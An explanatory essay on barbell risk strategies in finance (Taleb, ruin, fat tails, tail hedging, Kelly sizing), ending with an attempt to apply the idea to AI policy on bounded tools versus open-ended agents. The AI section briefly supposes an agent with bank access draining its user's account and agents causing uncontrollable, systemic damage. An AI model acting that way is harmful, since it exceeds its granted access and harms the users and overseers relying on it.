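# Barbell strategies for AI: bold use of bounded tools, restraint on open-ended agents

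## What a barbell strategy is

A barbell strategy manages risk by combining extreme caution in one place with bold bets in another, with nothing in between. The term comes from investing, but some proposals about artificial intelligence (AI) have the same shape. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants societies to build powerful AI tools that stay under human control, and to refuse to build systems that are at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, made a similar case in Seoul in September 2026, according to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026). Neither man calls his proposal a barbell, so the label is an interpretation. How well it fits depends on what makes a barbell work in finance.

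### The bond barbell

A bond is a loan to a government or company, and its maturity is the date the borrower repays it. An investor using a barbell strategy buys bonds that mature very soon and bonds that mature far in the future, but none in between. A bullet strategy is the opposite, with only intermediate maturities. A ladder strategy spreads the maturities evenly over the years.

Researchers who studied bank portfolios in the 1970s called the barbell a "dumbbell". *Bond Portfolio Strategies, Returns, and Skewness* (1977) summarises why several of them thought it the best strategy for a bank. The shortest bonds carry the least liquidity risk, which is the risk of having to sell at a loss to raise cash quickly. The longest bonds generally pay the highest yield. A bank that holds both gets safety from the short bonds and income from the long ones, while intermediate bonds are the best source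 of neither. The structure is still common. ICBA, a trade association of American community banks, tells readers that their bank's bond portfolio is probably either a ladder or a barbell.

Seaman, in *YouTube T4-40*, gives a more technical argument by comparing a bullet and a barbell with the same cost and the same duration, a measure of how strongly a bond's price reacts to interest rates. The barbell has greater convexity, which means that when rates move a long way in either direction, its price ends up higher than duration alone would predict, and by a wider margin than the bullet's. This is because duration grows in line with maturity, while convexity grows with the square of maturity. For example, if bonds pay everything at maturity, equal amounts in two-year and ten-year bonds have an average maturity of six years, the same as a single six-year bond, but the average squared maturity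 is 52 for the pair and 36 for the single bond.

The case for the bond barbell has little to do with survival, since by this reasoning a bank that holds five-year bonds gives up only a little liquidity and a little yield. The bond barbell also doesn't keep the risky end small. The typical split is half and half, according to GuruFocus' *Nassim Taleb's Portfolio Approach*, and long bonds can lose a lot of value when interest rates jump. The version that people apply in other fields comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who kept the structure but changed the reason for it.

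### Taleb's version

Taleb traded options before he became known for his books on rare and extreme events, which he calls Black Swans. In *Antifragile* (2012) he sorts things by how they respond to disorder, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* goes through some of his examples. A glass on a table is fragile, because disturbance can only hurt it. A rock is robust, because disturbance barely affects it. An antifragile thing, such as a financial option, gains from disturbance. Suppose oil costs $10 and a trader pays $1 for the right to buy it at $10 next year. If the price rises to $20, the trader makes $9. If it falls to $2, the trader lets the option lapse and loses $1. Large price swings favor the trader, because the loss can't exceed $1 and the gain has no fixed limit.

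The barbell is Taleb's way of getting into that sort of position without forecasting. Value Investing World's *Nassim Taleb and barbells* (2013) collects passages from the book in which he describes it as "a combination of extremes kept separate, with avoidance of the middle". The two ends need not be the same size. In his main example, an investor keeps 90 percent of the money in cash and puts the other 10 percent into the riskiest securities available. An investor who starts with $100,000 would still have $90,000 in the worst case, where every risky bet fails. If $1,000 of the risky money went into a company whose shares rose fiftyfold, the investor would have at least $140,000, even if all the other bets failed.

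The investor knows the largest possible loss in advance without estimating how risky the securities are, because the loss can't exceed the amount invested in them. Taleb adds that the cash must be protected from inflation. This condition is important because the investor could lose more than 10 percent if the cash also lost value.

A second investor instead puts the whole $100,000 into securities that an adviser rates as medium risk. The rating depends on an estimate of how often bad years come and how bad they get. Taleb calls the medium attitude to risk "a sucker game" because such estimates can be hugely wrong, especially for rare events, which leave little data. If the adviser is wrong, the investor may lose everything while believing the position was moderate.

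Taleb's objection to the middle is overstated for ordinary share funds. A broad fund can lose half its value, but it loses everything only if nearly every company in it fails. The objection is stronger when the investor has borrowed to buy, or when all the holdings share a hidden fault. So Taleb is better read as saying that the middle is dangerous when a measurement error could be hiding the risk of total loss, not merely because it lies between two extremes.

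Taleb thinks people who judge the barbell by its return have missed the point. He regards it as insurance on the investor's survival: "it is a necessity, not an option". Homeowners likewise insure their houses without asking whether the premium would have earned more in shares. Taleb cites with approval the fund manager Ray Dalio's rule that anyone making speculative bets should first make sure the probability of the unacceptable is nil. He counts any arrangement that achieves this as a barbell, whether or not it contains cash.

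A good year for medium-risk portfolios is not evidence against the barbell, just as a year without a fire is not evidence against fire insurance. But the case for the barbell is only as strong as the case that a fatal outcome is possible. Where no outcome would be fatal, it makes sense to compare the barbell with other strategies on returns.

Taleb also applies the pattern outside investing. One of his examples, which GuruFocus repeats, is Franz Kafka, who worked for an insurance company and wrote fiction. His salary did not depend on the fiction, so he could write as strangely as he liked without risking his income. The two ends can also come one after the other. The Deep Dish, a personal blog, describes Taleb's "serial barbell", in which people like the essayist Montaigne spent one period of their lives in pure action and a later one in pure reflection.

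### Ruin and fat tails

"Ruin" is a term from probability theory and insurance for a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and may win it back, but one who loses all of it has to leave the table, however good the next hand would have been. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give this example in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, along with a biological one, the extinction of a species.

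Small risks of ruin add up in a way that small losses do not. A person might reasonably accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin once, but the same reasoning would justify accepting it again. Someone who takes that chance ten thousand times, with the same odds each time, has about a 63 percent probability of ruin, and the probability approaches certainty with further repetitions.

The other term, "fat tails", describes how extreme events are distributed. Taleb and colleagues explain it by contrasting wealth, which has fat tails, with weight, which has thin ones. One rich person can own more than the poorest two billion people together, but no one weighs as much as ten average adults. Adding an impossible 750-kilogram person to a thousand adults of 75 kilograms raises the average weight by less than one percent. Adding one billionaire to a thousand people with $100,000 each raises average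 wealth to about $1.1 million. Where tails are fat, a single case can exceed all the others combined, so a sample that lacks that case is a poor guide to the total.

This is why Taleb distrusts measured risk. Before the financial crash of 2008, economic data going back to the 1980s had looked so stable that economists named the period "the great moderation". Meanwhile, financial firms had grown more dependent on one another, so a failure in one could bring down the rest. Taleb and colleagues use this case to argue that interdependence itself fattens the tails. Independent shocks mostly cancel out, but linked shocks can reinforce one another, which makes a long calm record poor evidence of safety.

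### Local harm and systemic harm

Much of the 2014 paper is an argument against being careful about everything, even though ruin is so serious. The precautionary principle already existed in international law. Under the Rio Declaration, for instance, governments are not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics complained that such a principle could block almost any new activity. Taleb and his co-authors accept that people can misuse it in this way, so they narrow it.

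They distinguish between harm that stays where it happens and harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. A bridge collapse is a disaster for the people on the bridge, but the rest of the country survives, investigators find the fault, and engineers build the next bridge differently. For local harm like this, the authors recommend ordinary risk management, which means estimating probabilities, weighing possible harm against benefits, reducing the damage where possible, and learning from accidents. This works because a miscalculation does limited damage and people survive to learn from it. With systemic and irreversible harm, the evidence comes too late to be of use. The authors would therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that those who want to act must show with near-certainty that the action is safe.

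They then combine this distinction with the one between thin and fat tails, which gives four cases:

| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle applies |

Only one cell of the four calls for a refusal.

Part of the support for this rule is an argument that harm lasting forever is infinitely large, so even a tiny probability of it yields an infinite expected harm that no finite benefit can offset. Taken literally, this would forbid precautions as well as risks, because almost any action has some conceivable path to catastrophe, and so does inaction. The paper partly addresses this problem by reserving the principle for "genuine" risks of ruin. It treats some other risks as practically zero, on the ground that life on Earth has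 survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But a new technology has no such record, so somebody still has to judge whether its risk is genuine. The case for the barbell strategy doesn't depend on infinite harm. It is enough that ruin allows no second attempt and that repeated small chances of it accumulate.

The paper proposes making this judgement by looking at how a thing connects to everything else and asking whether harm could spread, without trying to compute a probability. It applies this test to two cases. It places nuclear energy, in small amounts, under ordinary risk management, because specialists have studied the risks at length and the damage from a meltdown, though it can be great, stays well short of global. It places genetically modified crops under the precautionary principle, because they can cross-breed with wild plants, nobody can separate the two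 afterwards, and the crops reach almost everyone through processed food.

The second verdict is easier to dispute. By 2014, genetically modified varieties made up almost 90 percent of American corn, and no catastrophe had followed. The paper holds that the absence of ruin so far is no argument against the possibility of ruin. This is consistent with the rest of the paper, but it leaves opponents with little they could say in reply. The policy depends almost entirely on how modified crops are classified. The paper grants that in traditional selective breeding, a harmful variation dies out locally before it can spread. A biologist who thinks the same is true of modified crops will put them in a different cell of the table and arrive at the opposite policy, even while agreeing with the paper about ruin.

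### Where boldness is allowed

The bold end of a barbell can hold only bets whose failure would do local rather than systemic harm. How likely they are to fail matters little. Most of the speculative securities in Taleb's portfolio may well become worthless, and the investor can live with that because the cash is untouched. If the investor borrows against the cash to buy more of the same shares, the shares are no riskier than before, but the investor can now lose the other 90 percent too if they fail, and the portfolio only looks like a barbell. A venture that will very probably succeed still doesn't belong at the bold end if its failure would be final for everyone.

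The distinction also favours taking risks through tinkering, in which people make many small changes and test each one in real use. Taleb and colleagues contrast this with large engineered schemes. They name the Internet and Wikipedia as products of tinkering. Their example of a large scheme is an attempt to modernise air traffic control that cost between $3 billion and $6 billion and changed nothing, because the engineers could not evaluate the risks of switching over. Many small failures are survivable and instructive. But local risks can stop being local as use grows, and Taleb and colleagues would invoke precaution against nuclear energy too if that happened.

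The AI proposals likewise sort systems by how far their harm could spread. Aguirre says that societies can govern the dangers of AI tools, as they can those of other powerful technologies, but that autonomous systems smarter than people threaten human control altogether. Yampolskiy told his audience in Seoul that a narrow system usually fails within its limited task, whereas a general agent can fail across many areas and in ways its developers may not foresee. These claims can be disputed in the same way as the verdict on modified crops. For example, a tool with one narrow function may still cause widespread harm if a billion people rely on it.

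Not every call for a ban is a barbell strategy, either. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti describes a draft bill that his non-profit, ControlAI, has shared with congressional offices. The bill would prohibit superintelligence, which he defines as fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control, but allow other AI development. It would therefore forbid one extreme and leave the middle open. Taleb's investor would ask how anyone could measure in advance how close a system in the middle already was to that extreme.

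## Why a barbell limits losses, and what it requires

### The loss bound

Suppose an investor puts a fraction w of her wealth into a safe asset and the remaining 1 − w into bets that can lose no more than their stake. If every bet fails, she still has w, so her loss never exceeds 1 − w. In Taleb's 90/10 example the limit is 10 percent.

If an investor starts with one dollar, puts a fraction w in a safe asset that keeps its value, and puts the rest in bold bets with return R, final wealth is w + (1 − w)(1 + R). Since R can't fall below −1, final wealth can't fall below w. This minimum doesn't depend on the probabilities of different values of R, or on the chance that all the bets fail together. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) gives the example of someone with 80 percent in the safe asset, whose risk of losing more than 20 percent is zero under every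 possible model of returns.

A medium-risk portfolio has no limit of this kind, only an estimate of how likely large losses are. An investor might believe that yearly returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15 percent. A loss above 45 percent would then be more than three standard deviations from the average, with a probability of 0.13 percent, or about one year in 740. If the standard deviation is really 25 percent, the threshold is only 1.8 standard deviations from the average, and the probability of exceeding it is 3.6 percent, or one year in 28. That is about 27 times as likely as the investor believed.

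The investor can also misjudge the shape of the distribution, even with the correct standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 15 percent but returns follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of fat tails, the probability of losing more than 45 percent is 0.69 percent. That is five times the bell-curve figure. A barbell with 55 percent in cash can't lose more than 45 percent under either distribution.

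The cash alone limits the loss. An investor with 55 percent in cash and 45 percent in an ordinary share fund has the same worst case as one who puts the 45 percent into wild speculations. The limit on losses therefore justifies only the safe end of the barbell, and the bold end needs a separate justification.

The bound also covers only one round of betting. An investor who loses the whole 10 percent and then moves a tenth of the remaining cash into new bets puts part of the safe end at risk. If w is the share kept in cash each round and every bet fails, w^n of the original money is left after n rounds. With w = 0.9, ten rounds leave 35 percent. An investor who never refills the bold end keeps the original floor, but one bad round may then end the betting for good.

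One reviewer of Taleb's work objected that no asset is riskless. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, replies that all of quantitative finance needs a "numéraire", the unit in which people measure everything else, and that rejecting it would mean rejecting the whole field. That is a fair theoretical point, but his own condition that the cash must be protected from inflation still applies. If prices rise by 8 percent, $90,000 in cash buys what about $83,300 bought before, and the worst-case loss on a $100,000 portfolio is nearly 17 percent. Taleb's practical definition of a numéraire, as a basket whose variations do not affect the investor's welfare, is more useful. Whether such a basket exists is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between investors.

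### The maximum-entropy result

Geman, Geman and Taleb also give a more general argument for the barbell. They consider a bank or trader that knows very little about its future returns and whose clients and regulators limit how much it may lose. They ask what such an investor should assume about everything the limits don't specify.

Two constraints describe the bad outcomes, which are years that end at or below a threshold K, such as a 20 percent loss. The first fixes the probability ε of such a year, say at 5 percent. The second fixes the average result in those years, say at a 25 percent loss. Risk managers call the threshold "value at risk" and the average beyond it "expected shortfall".

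If returns follow a bell curve, the two constraints determine the whole curve, because it has only two parameters, its mean and its standard deviation. With the numbers above, the mean return is about −0.3 percent. If the investor tolerates an average bad-year loss of 26 percent instead of 25, the mean rises to 3.6 percent. An investor who assumes a bell curve can therefore expect a profit only by accepting a large enough tail loss, which Geman and colleagues describe as a "no free lunch" condition.

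The paper then drops the bell curve and uses entropy, which measures how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. For a distribution with density f, the entropy is −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx. If all we know about a die is that it has six faces, the distribution with the highest entropy gives each face a probability of one in six, and we would need knowledge we don't have to justify any other choice. The paper treats returns the same way, picking the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy the constraints.

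With the tail constraints alone, there is no highest. The other 95 percent of the probability could spread evenly between a 20 percent loss and a 100 percent gain, or a 1,000 percent gain, or any larger number, and the entropy would keep rising. The authors therefore add a third constraint, which fixes the average return over all years. Now there is exactly one solution, and it consists of two exponential curves placed back to back at K:

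- Below K: f(x) = (ε / a) · exp(−(K − x) / a)
- Above K: f(x) = ((1 − ε) / b) · exp(−(x − K) / b)

On average, bad outcomes fall below K by a, and the other outcomes exceed it by b. In the running example, with an overall average return of 5 percent, a is 5 percentage points and b is about 26.6. The chance of losing more than 40 percent is 0.09 percent, while the chance of gaining more than 50 percent is 6.8 percent. The investor makes money in only about 45 percent of years, because the most likely results lie just above K and the profit comes from a few large gains.

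As the average bad-year loss gets closer to the threshold, *a* shrinks and the left-hand curve narrows to a spike at K. In the limit, no loss is larger than 20 percent. The paper calls this special case a barbell, with certainty about the worst outcome and as much uncertainty as possible about the rest. It also includes a version with a fat right tail. If the investor fixes the average logarithm of 1 + |x| above K instead of the average return, the right-hand curve becomes a power law, which falls off more slowly and makes enormous gains more likely.

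The paper concludes that the barbell is "the optimal solution" under these constraints, where "optimal" means highest in entropy. Entropy here represents what the investor doesn't know, not what is good for her. The result also describes the returns of the whole portfolio, not its holdings. A share fund insured against falls of more than 20 percent satisfies the same limit as a mixture of cash and wild bets, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose the second. Recommending particular holdings therefore requires further arguments.

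Most of all, the result assumes that the investor can impose the limit on losses. Geman and colleagues accept that value at risk calculated from a model is ineffective on its own, and that robust protection means either paying for insurance or keeping enough of the portfolio in the safe asset. They also warn that stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once losses reach a set level, depend on how accurately the broker can execute them. For example, if a market closes 15 percent down and reopens 35 percent down, the broker cannot sell at a 20 percent loss.

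An investor who estimates the average bad-year loss from past data, instead of enforcing it, is in a worse position than the equations suggest. Under fat tails, that average is one of the hardest numbers to estimate, and the exponential curve on the left would make extreme losses look very rare. The theorem is useful when limits hold by construction, but it could be misleading when they are estimated from data.

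### Convexity

A barbell puts wild bets at the bold end for their convexity. A payoff is convex if a favourable surprise adds more to it than an equally large unfavourable one takes away. The following table compares three positions in a share that costs $100 today. One investor buys the share, another pays $5 for an option to buy it at $100 later, and a third sells that option and keeps the $5.

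| Final share price | Profit on the share | Profit for the option buyer | Profit for the option seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | −$40 | −$5 | +$5 |
| $90 | −$10 | −$5 | +$5 |
| $110 | +$10 | +$5 | −$5 |
| $140 | +$40 | +$35 | −$35 |

If final prices of $90 and $110 are equally likely, all three positions make zero on average. If the spread widens to $60 and $140, the average price is unchanged and the share still makes zero on average, but the option buyer makes an average of $15 and the seller loses the same amount. The general rule is Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Someone who doesn't know which way prices will go can still profit from a convex position if prices move further than the option's price allows for.

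The seller's column illustrates the fragile middle. The seller collects small, regular profits while the share price stays calm or falls, and the record keeps looking better until a large rise wipes out the profits.

The effect is much stronger for options that pay only after extreme moves. By Taleb's figures, the same rise in the market's expected volatility multiplies an option's value by 16 if its strike price is five standard deviations from the current price, and by 144 if it is ten away.

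A convex bet can still be a bad one if it costs too much. If the option in the table cost $25, the buyer would lose $5 on average even with final prices of $60 and $140. A lottery ticket has a capped loss and a huge possible gain, yet most people who buy one lose money. Sellers know that buyers like large possible gains, so they can charge for them. The dispute over crash insurance below is about whether they charge too much.

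### Survival over many periods

The loss bound describes how large a loss can be, but survival depends on how often someone risks a fatal one. Let h be the hazard, the probability of ruin in one period given survival until then. The chance of surviving one period is 1 − h, so if the hazard stays constant, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − h)^n.

| Hazard per year | Survival for 10 years | Survival for 50 years | Survival for 100 years |
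|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A gamble can have a high expected value even if it almost certainly ends in ruin. An investor might face a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything for good, with her wealth growing by 20 percent in each year she survives. Her expected wealth then grows by 18.8 percent a year. After 500 years it is enormous, but the chance that she has any money left is about 0.7 percent. She would accept the gamble if she cared only about expected value, but she would have good reason to refuse it because she lives through only one run of years.

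By the formula, people can survive a hazard indefinitely if it falls fast enough, although a constant hazard is fatal in the long run. If the hazard starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 percent. Hazards therefore don't all have to be zero, as Taleb's rule about the unacceptable sometimes seems to require. But it matters a lot whether people learn to make an activity safer quickly enough as they go.

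When the loss bound holds, the bold end adds nothing to the hazard. What remains is the hazard of the safe end itself.

### Diversification and the Kelly rule

Most of this may be familiar to economists. In the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz and James Tobin developed in the 1950s, every investor holds a mixture of a riskless asset and a single risky fund, and a cautious investor holds less of the fund. This looks like a barbell, and Geman and colleagues mention it as a predecessor. But Markowitz's investor wants the smallest variance (the square of the standard deviation) for a given expected return, and so spreads money across many assets whose movements partly cancel out. Geman and colleagues say that their method takes the exact opposite view of the risky part.

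Their defence is that variance is a poor measure of risk. It penalises unexpected gains as much as unexpected losses, which makes sense only in special cases, such as when the possible gains and losses are symmetric. The theory also relies on correlations between assets, which are too unstable to measure precisely. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they only weaken the case for minimising variance and don't show that speculative bets pay better than a diversified fund. An investor who has already capped her losses with cash can choose either.

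A barbell investor should also diversify somewhat within the bold end, because it depends on rare successes and many small bets make at least one success more likely. Suppose each bet has a 2 percent chance of a huge gain and otherwise fails. The chance of at least one success is 18 percent with ten independent bets and 87 percent with a hundred.

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, poses a different challenge. It gives the share of her wealth a gambler should stake to make that wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The share is p − (1 − p)/b, where p is the probability of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked. For an even-odds bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, the share is 20 percent. For a long shot with a 2 percent chance of winning $60 per dollar, it is less than 0.4 percent, although the bet earns 22 cents per dollar on average.

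A barbell investor who stakes 10 percent on every bet is therefore too timid in the first case and much too bold in the second. If she repeatedly puts 10 percent of her current wealth on that one long shot, her average wealth grows by 2.2 percent per round, but her typical wealth shrinks by about 6 percent. The average is higher because it includes a few improbable winning streaks. If she instead splits the same 10 percent among a hundred independent long shots each round, her typical wealth grows by about 1.8 percent. So the barbell protects her against a single disaster, but she can still lose money slowly if she sizes her bets badly.

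The weakness of the Kelly rule, as Geman and colleagues point out, is that it requires a firm worst case and fairly precise knowledge of future returns, such as their average. If our gambler stakes 20 percent of her money at even odds because she believes her chance of winning is 60 percent, but the true chance is 50 percent, her typical wealth falls by about 2 percent per round. An investor can combine the two methods by using a barbell to set the most she could lose and a cautious version of Kelly to divide that amount among her bets.

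Both methods warn against borrowing. Brown (2026) writes in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* that mathematics limits how fast a portfolio can compound. Situational Awareness, a fund that bet on AI companies with borrowed money, gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026 and lost 65 percent in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September* (2026). An investment of £100 in January would have grown to £539 by the end of June and fallen to about £189 by the end of September, while someone who invested at the start of July would have lost 65 percent. The fund's founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later wrote that "the fund itself should never have been at risk".

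### What crash protection costs

Cash is the simplest way to limit losses, but it earns little. An investor can instead hold mostly shares and buy put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price and so pay out in a crash. The options are a small convex bet that protects a large risky holding, whereas in Taleb's example a large holding of cash lets the investor make small risky bets. In quiet years the options expire worthless and the investor buys new ones, a steady loss that traders call the "bleed".

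Universa Investments, a Miami firm that Mark Spitznagel founded in 2007 and that Taleb advises, sells this kind of protection. Its most prominent critic has been AQR Capital Management, a much larger investment firm. The disagreement goes back at least to 2012, when Antti Ilmanen, now a principal at AQR, concluded that investors should forgo such insurance and consider selling it to others. Taleb published a rebuttal in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2013).

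The argument resumed in 2020, when American shares fell 34 percent between 19 February and 23 March and Universa reported a return of 3,612 percent for March. AQR responded in *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) that headlines about such gains usually leave out the strategy's "generally high long-term cost". Taleb called AQR's work flawed on Twitter, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020), and a public quarrel with AQR's co-founder Cliff Asness followed. Asness does not oppose tail insurance in principle, and BloombergQuint's *Black Swan Author Spars With Quant Legend Over Tail Risk Hedges* notes that his own firm offers a product of this kind.

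Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* reports that Universa calculates its return by dividing its profit by the capital needed to hold the options for that period, leaving out the premiums clients paid in earlier years. A conventional return of 3,612 percent on the roughly $6 billion of assets Universa stated at the time would have meant a profit of $217 billion. Universa's chief operating officer, Brandon Yarckin, gave a more informative example. A client who protected $1 billion of shares with $5 million of options in January 2020, took out $200 million in March and lost the remaining $5 million in the rally would have made $195 million over the year.

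This has to be weighed against an average cost of about 1.7 percent of the protected portfolio per year, according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg who had heard the firm's pitch. If both figures are right, the payout from one crash like that of 2020 would cover about eleven years of protection. Whether the insurance is cheap or expensive then depends on how often such crashes come, which is the kind of number Taleb thinks nobody can estimate well.

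Universa prefers to judge the whole portfolio. An investor with 98 percent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 2 percent in Universa would have earned 11.8 percent a year over the firm's first 15 years, against 9.6 percent for the index alone. At those rates, $100 grows to about $533 with the hedge and $396 without it. *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World* (Segal, 2020) describes an earlier client letter that gives similar figures for a hypothetical portfolio with 3.33 percent in the hedge. That portfolio gained 0.4 percent in March 2020, while the index fell 12.4 percent.

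Spitznagel explains that large losses do disproportionate damage when returns compound. An investor who loses half her money needs a gain of 100 percent to recover, so avoiding a few crashes can be worth many small premiums. However, Universa's calculation assumes that the client adds to the hedge every quarter after it loses money and moves the winnings into shares after a crash. Few people are that disciplined, and Universa tailors its hedges to each client, so the figures may not match any particular client's results.

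AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* (2022) gives broader evidence, showing that an index of tail-hedging funds has had a negative average return since 2008 and that a simple strategy of buying puts has lost money since 2000. The protection also depends on how fast the market falls. Between January and September 2022, when shares sank gradually, the puts returned 3.9 percent, while trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, returned 35.6 percent. In the sudden crash of 2020, the puts made large gains and trend-following made almost none. AQR thinks slow declines do more harm to long-term investors, and *Tail Risk Hedging*, by Ilmanen, Thapar and colleagues, also prefers trend-following because it costs less.

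The average return is poor partly because options tend to be expensive relative to how much prices later move. Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium* cites figures showing that between 1990 and 2018, option prices implied an average volatility of 19.3 percent, while actual volatility averaged 15.1 percent.

Taleb replies that ordinary index puts, which he says traders call "sucker puts", respond to everyday volatility and not to extreme events. If so, their poor returns would be weak evidence about options that pay only in a disaster. But AQR's index of actual tail-hedging funds has done badly too, so this can't be the whole answer. His stronger reply is that anyone counting the cost of insurance should also count the returns on investments the owner would not have made without it. He says many investors, including himself, would otherwise have stayed out of shares altogether. For them, the right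 comparison is between insured shares and cash, so a hedge that loses money by itself can still be worth buying.

This reply depends on what the investor would otherwise have done. Someone who would have held the same shares anyway gets no such benefit, and could instead own fewer of them. AQR's *Pathetic Protection* uses historical and simulated data to compare buying puts with moving part of the money into cash, and finds that cash usually reduces losses more effectively. This is evidence for building a barbell with cash rather than puts.

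The California pension fund CalPERS shows how hard it can be to keep paying for a hedge. It began a pilot programme in 2017 with Universa and LongTail Alpha. In the year to June 2019 the hedges lowered its return by 0.04 percentage points, or roughly $140 million, according to Financial Advisor's *CalPERS Forfeited A $1 Billion Payday By Scrapping Market Hedge*. A new investment chief, Ben Meng, decided to end the programme in October 2019 because he thought it cost too much and better alternatives existed. It would have earned about $1 billion in the crash five months later, enough to cover some seven years at that cost. CalPERS said its other measures had offset $11 billion of losses in the crash. Taleb replied that, by his rough estimate, those measures had cost the fund around $30 billion the year before.

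Meng's decision wasn't foolish given what he knew, because he couldn't have foreseen the pandemic. But the insurance visibly cost money every year and showed no benefit until the crash. Segal observes that most investment chiefs don't stay in the job long enough to see a hedge pay off.

### Five conditions

A barbell does what its supporters promise only under certain conditions.

1. **A safe asset exists.** Something has to keep its value, measured in what the holder actually needs, whatever happens to the bets. Cash fails this test when prices rise quickly.

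2. **Losses at the bold end are capped.** Each bet can lose its stake and nothing more, and the holder knows this without relying on a model. Borrowing breaks the cap, and so does selling options.

3. **The ends are separate.** A failure at the bold end cannot damage the safe end. An investor whose bank fails in the same crash as her speculations has no separation, even if each bet could lose only its stake. Bonds are a doubtful safe end for a similar reason. Universa calls their ability to offset falling shares "statistical, rather than mechanical", and in 2022 bonds and shares fell together.

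4. **The bold end is convex.** Favourable surprises bring more than equally large unfavourable ones take away, and the price of the bets doesn't use up the difference. If this fails, the holder may survive perfectly well but has no good reason to prefer wild bets to ordinary ones.

5. **One holder controls the weights.** Somebody can decide how much goes to each end and keep to it, through long quiet periods when the caution looks wasteful and after losses when it is tempting to raid the safe end. An investor with her own money can do this if she has the patience. In an organisation, a successor can undo it.

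## Translating the barbell to AI: bounded tools and open-ended agents

To test these conditions on AI, we first have to decide what corresponds to the cash and what corresponds to the bets. The two obvious ways to do this lead to nearly opposite policies, and neither is what people usually mean by a "barbell" for AI.

### Existing uses of the word

Most people who apply the barbell to AI are writing about careers and business. In *How to Prepare for the Next 5 Years*, Alberto advises his newsletter readers to spend part of their time on skills that have always been useful, such as clear writing and managing people, and part on experimenting with AI tools far more than their jobs require. The middle to avoid is passive familiarity, which means following AI news without learning to use AI.

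This is a fairly ordinary barbell, because the reader can lose only the time spent on experiments, and one person controls how much that is. The warning about the middle is exaggerated, since someone who merely reads about AI isn't ruined. Alberto also points out that the barbell has no rule for when to rebalance, and a government would have the same problem deciding when to allow something it had forbidden. But his advice is about how to live with whatever AI companies build, and he doesn't discuss what they should build.

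Taleb's readily available remarks about AI mostly concern share prices. By June 2023 he was warning of a bubble in AI stocks (Business Insider, 2023). *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility* (Kniazhevich, 2026) quotes him as saying that "someone will make a lot of money in AI", though not necessarily today's leading companies. He also thought investors were paying too little attention to the risk of a large fall. In October 2026 he cited Apple as a pioneer that ran into trouble, since it effectively founded the personal computer market but later came close to bankruptcy, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), a report in Ukrainian. These views about who will profit from AI don't show that he supports a ban on AI agents, though the case for one can borrow his reasoning about ruin.

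### Two translations

One translation, the ban version, treats bounded tools as the bets and a ban on open-ended agents as the safe end. A bounded tool is an AI system whose actions people limit in advance, while keeping the important decisions for themselves. A lawyer might use one to draft contracts, which she then checks and signs. An open-ended agent is a general AI system that chooses and carries out long sequences of actions towards a goal with little human approval. A company might tell one to increase sales and leave it running for a month. Under the ban version, a society would adopt bounded tools quickly, accept that many will disappoint, and refuse to build open-ended agents.

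The other translation, the budget version, treats the tools as the cash. A government or company would spend 90 percent of its AI money on proven tools and 10 percent on frontier agents, the most capable ones available. This version leaves out the reason Taleb's portfolio works, although it looks more like his portfolio because it has the same numbers and puts the wildest technology at the bold end.

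Taleb's investor can lose only the 10 percent he puts into bold bets, because R, the return on those bets, can't fall below −1. The return on an agent has no such limit. Suppose a company worth $100 million spends $10 million on an agent, and the agent does $90 million of damage to the rest of the business. The company has lost everything, and R is −10. Spending only $1 million on the agent would have raised the damage needed to ruin the company by just 10 percent, to $99 million.

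There is also no reason to expect a cheaper agent to do less damage, because the damage depends on what the agent can access. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with access to its user's bank account so that it can shop for them. Such an agent could also drain the account. If the subscription costs $20 and the account holds $50,000, the user is risking $50,020.

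For a whole society, separation also fails, because the proven tools run on the same networks and depend on the same institutions as the agents. An agent that did systemic harm would damage the 90 percent too. The budget version then has the proportions of a barbell but no floor under its losses, like the portfolio of an investor who has borrowed against the cash.

A single firm can still use the budget version if its agents can cause only local losses. For example, an online retailer might spend 90 percent of its AI budget on translation and sales forecasting, and the other 10 percent on agents that try to redesign its warehouse software. The agents work on a copy of the software with invented customer data, no internet connection and a fixed limit on computing. The retailer loses the 10 percent if they produce nothing useful, but may benefit for years if one of them finds a much faster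 way to pack orders. This is a real barbell only while the agents' work stays inside the test environment, because once the retailer installs the new software, its possible loss depends on how well its engineers have checked the code.

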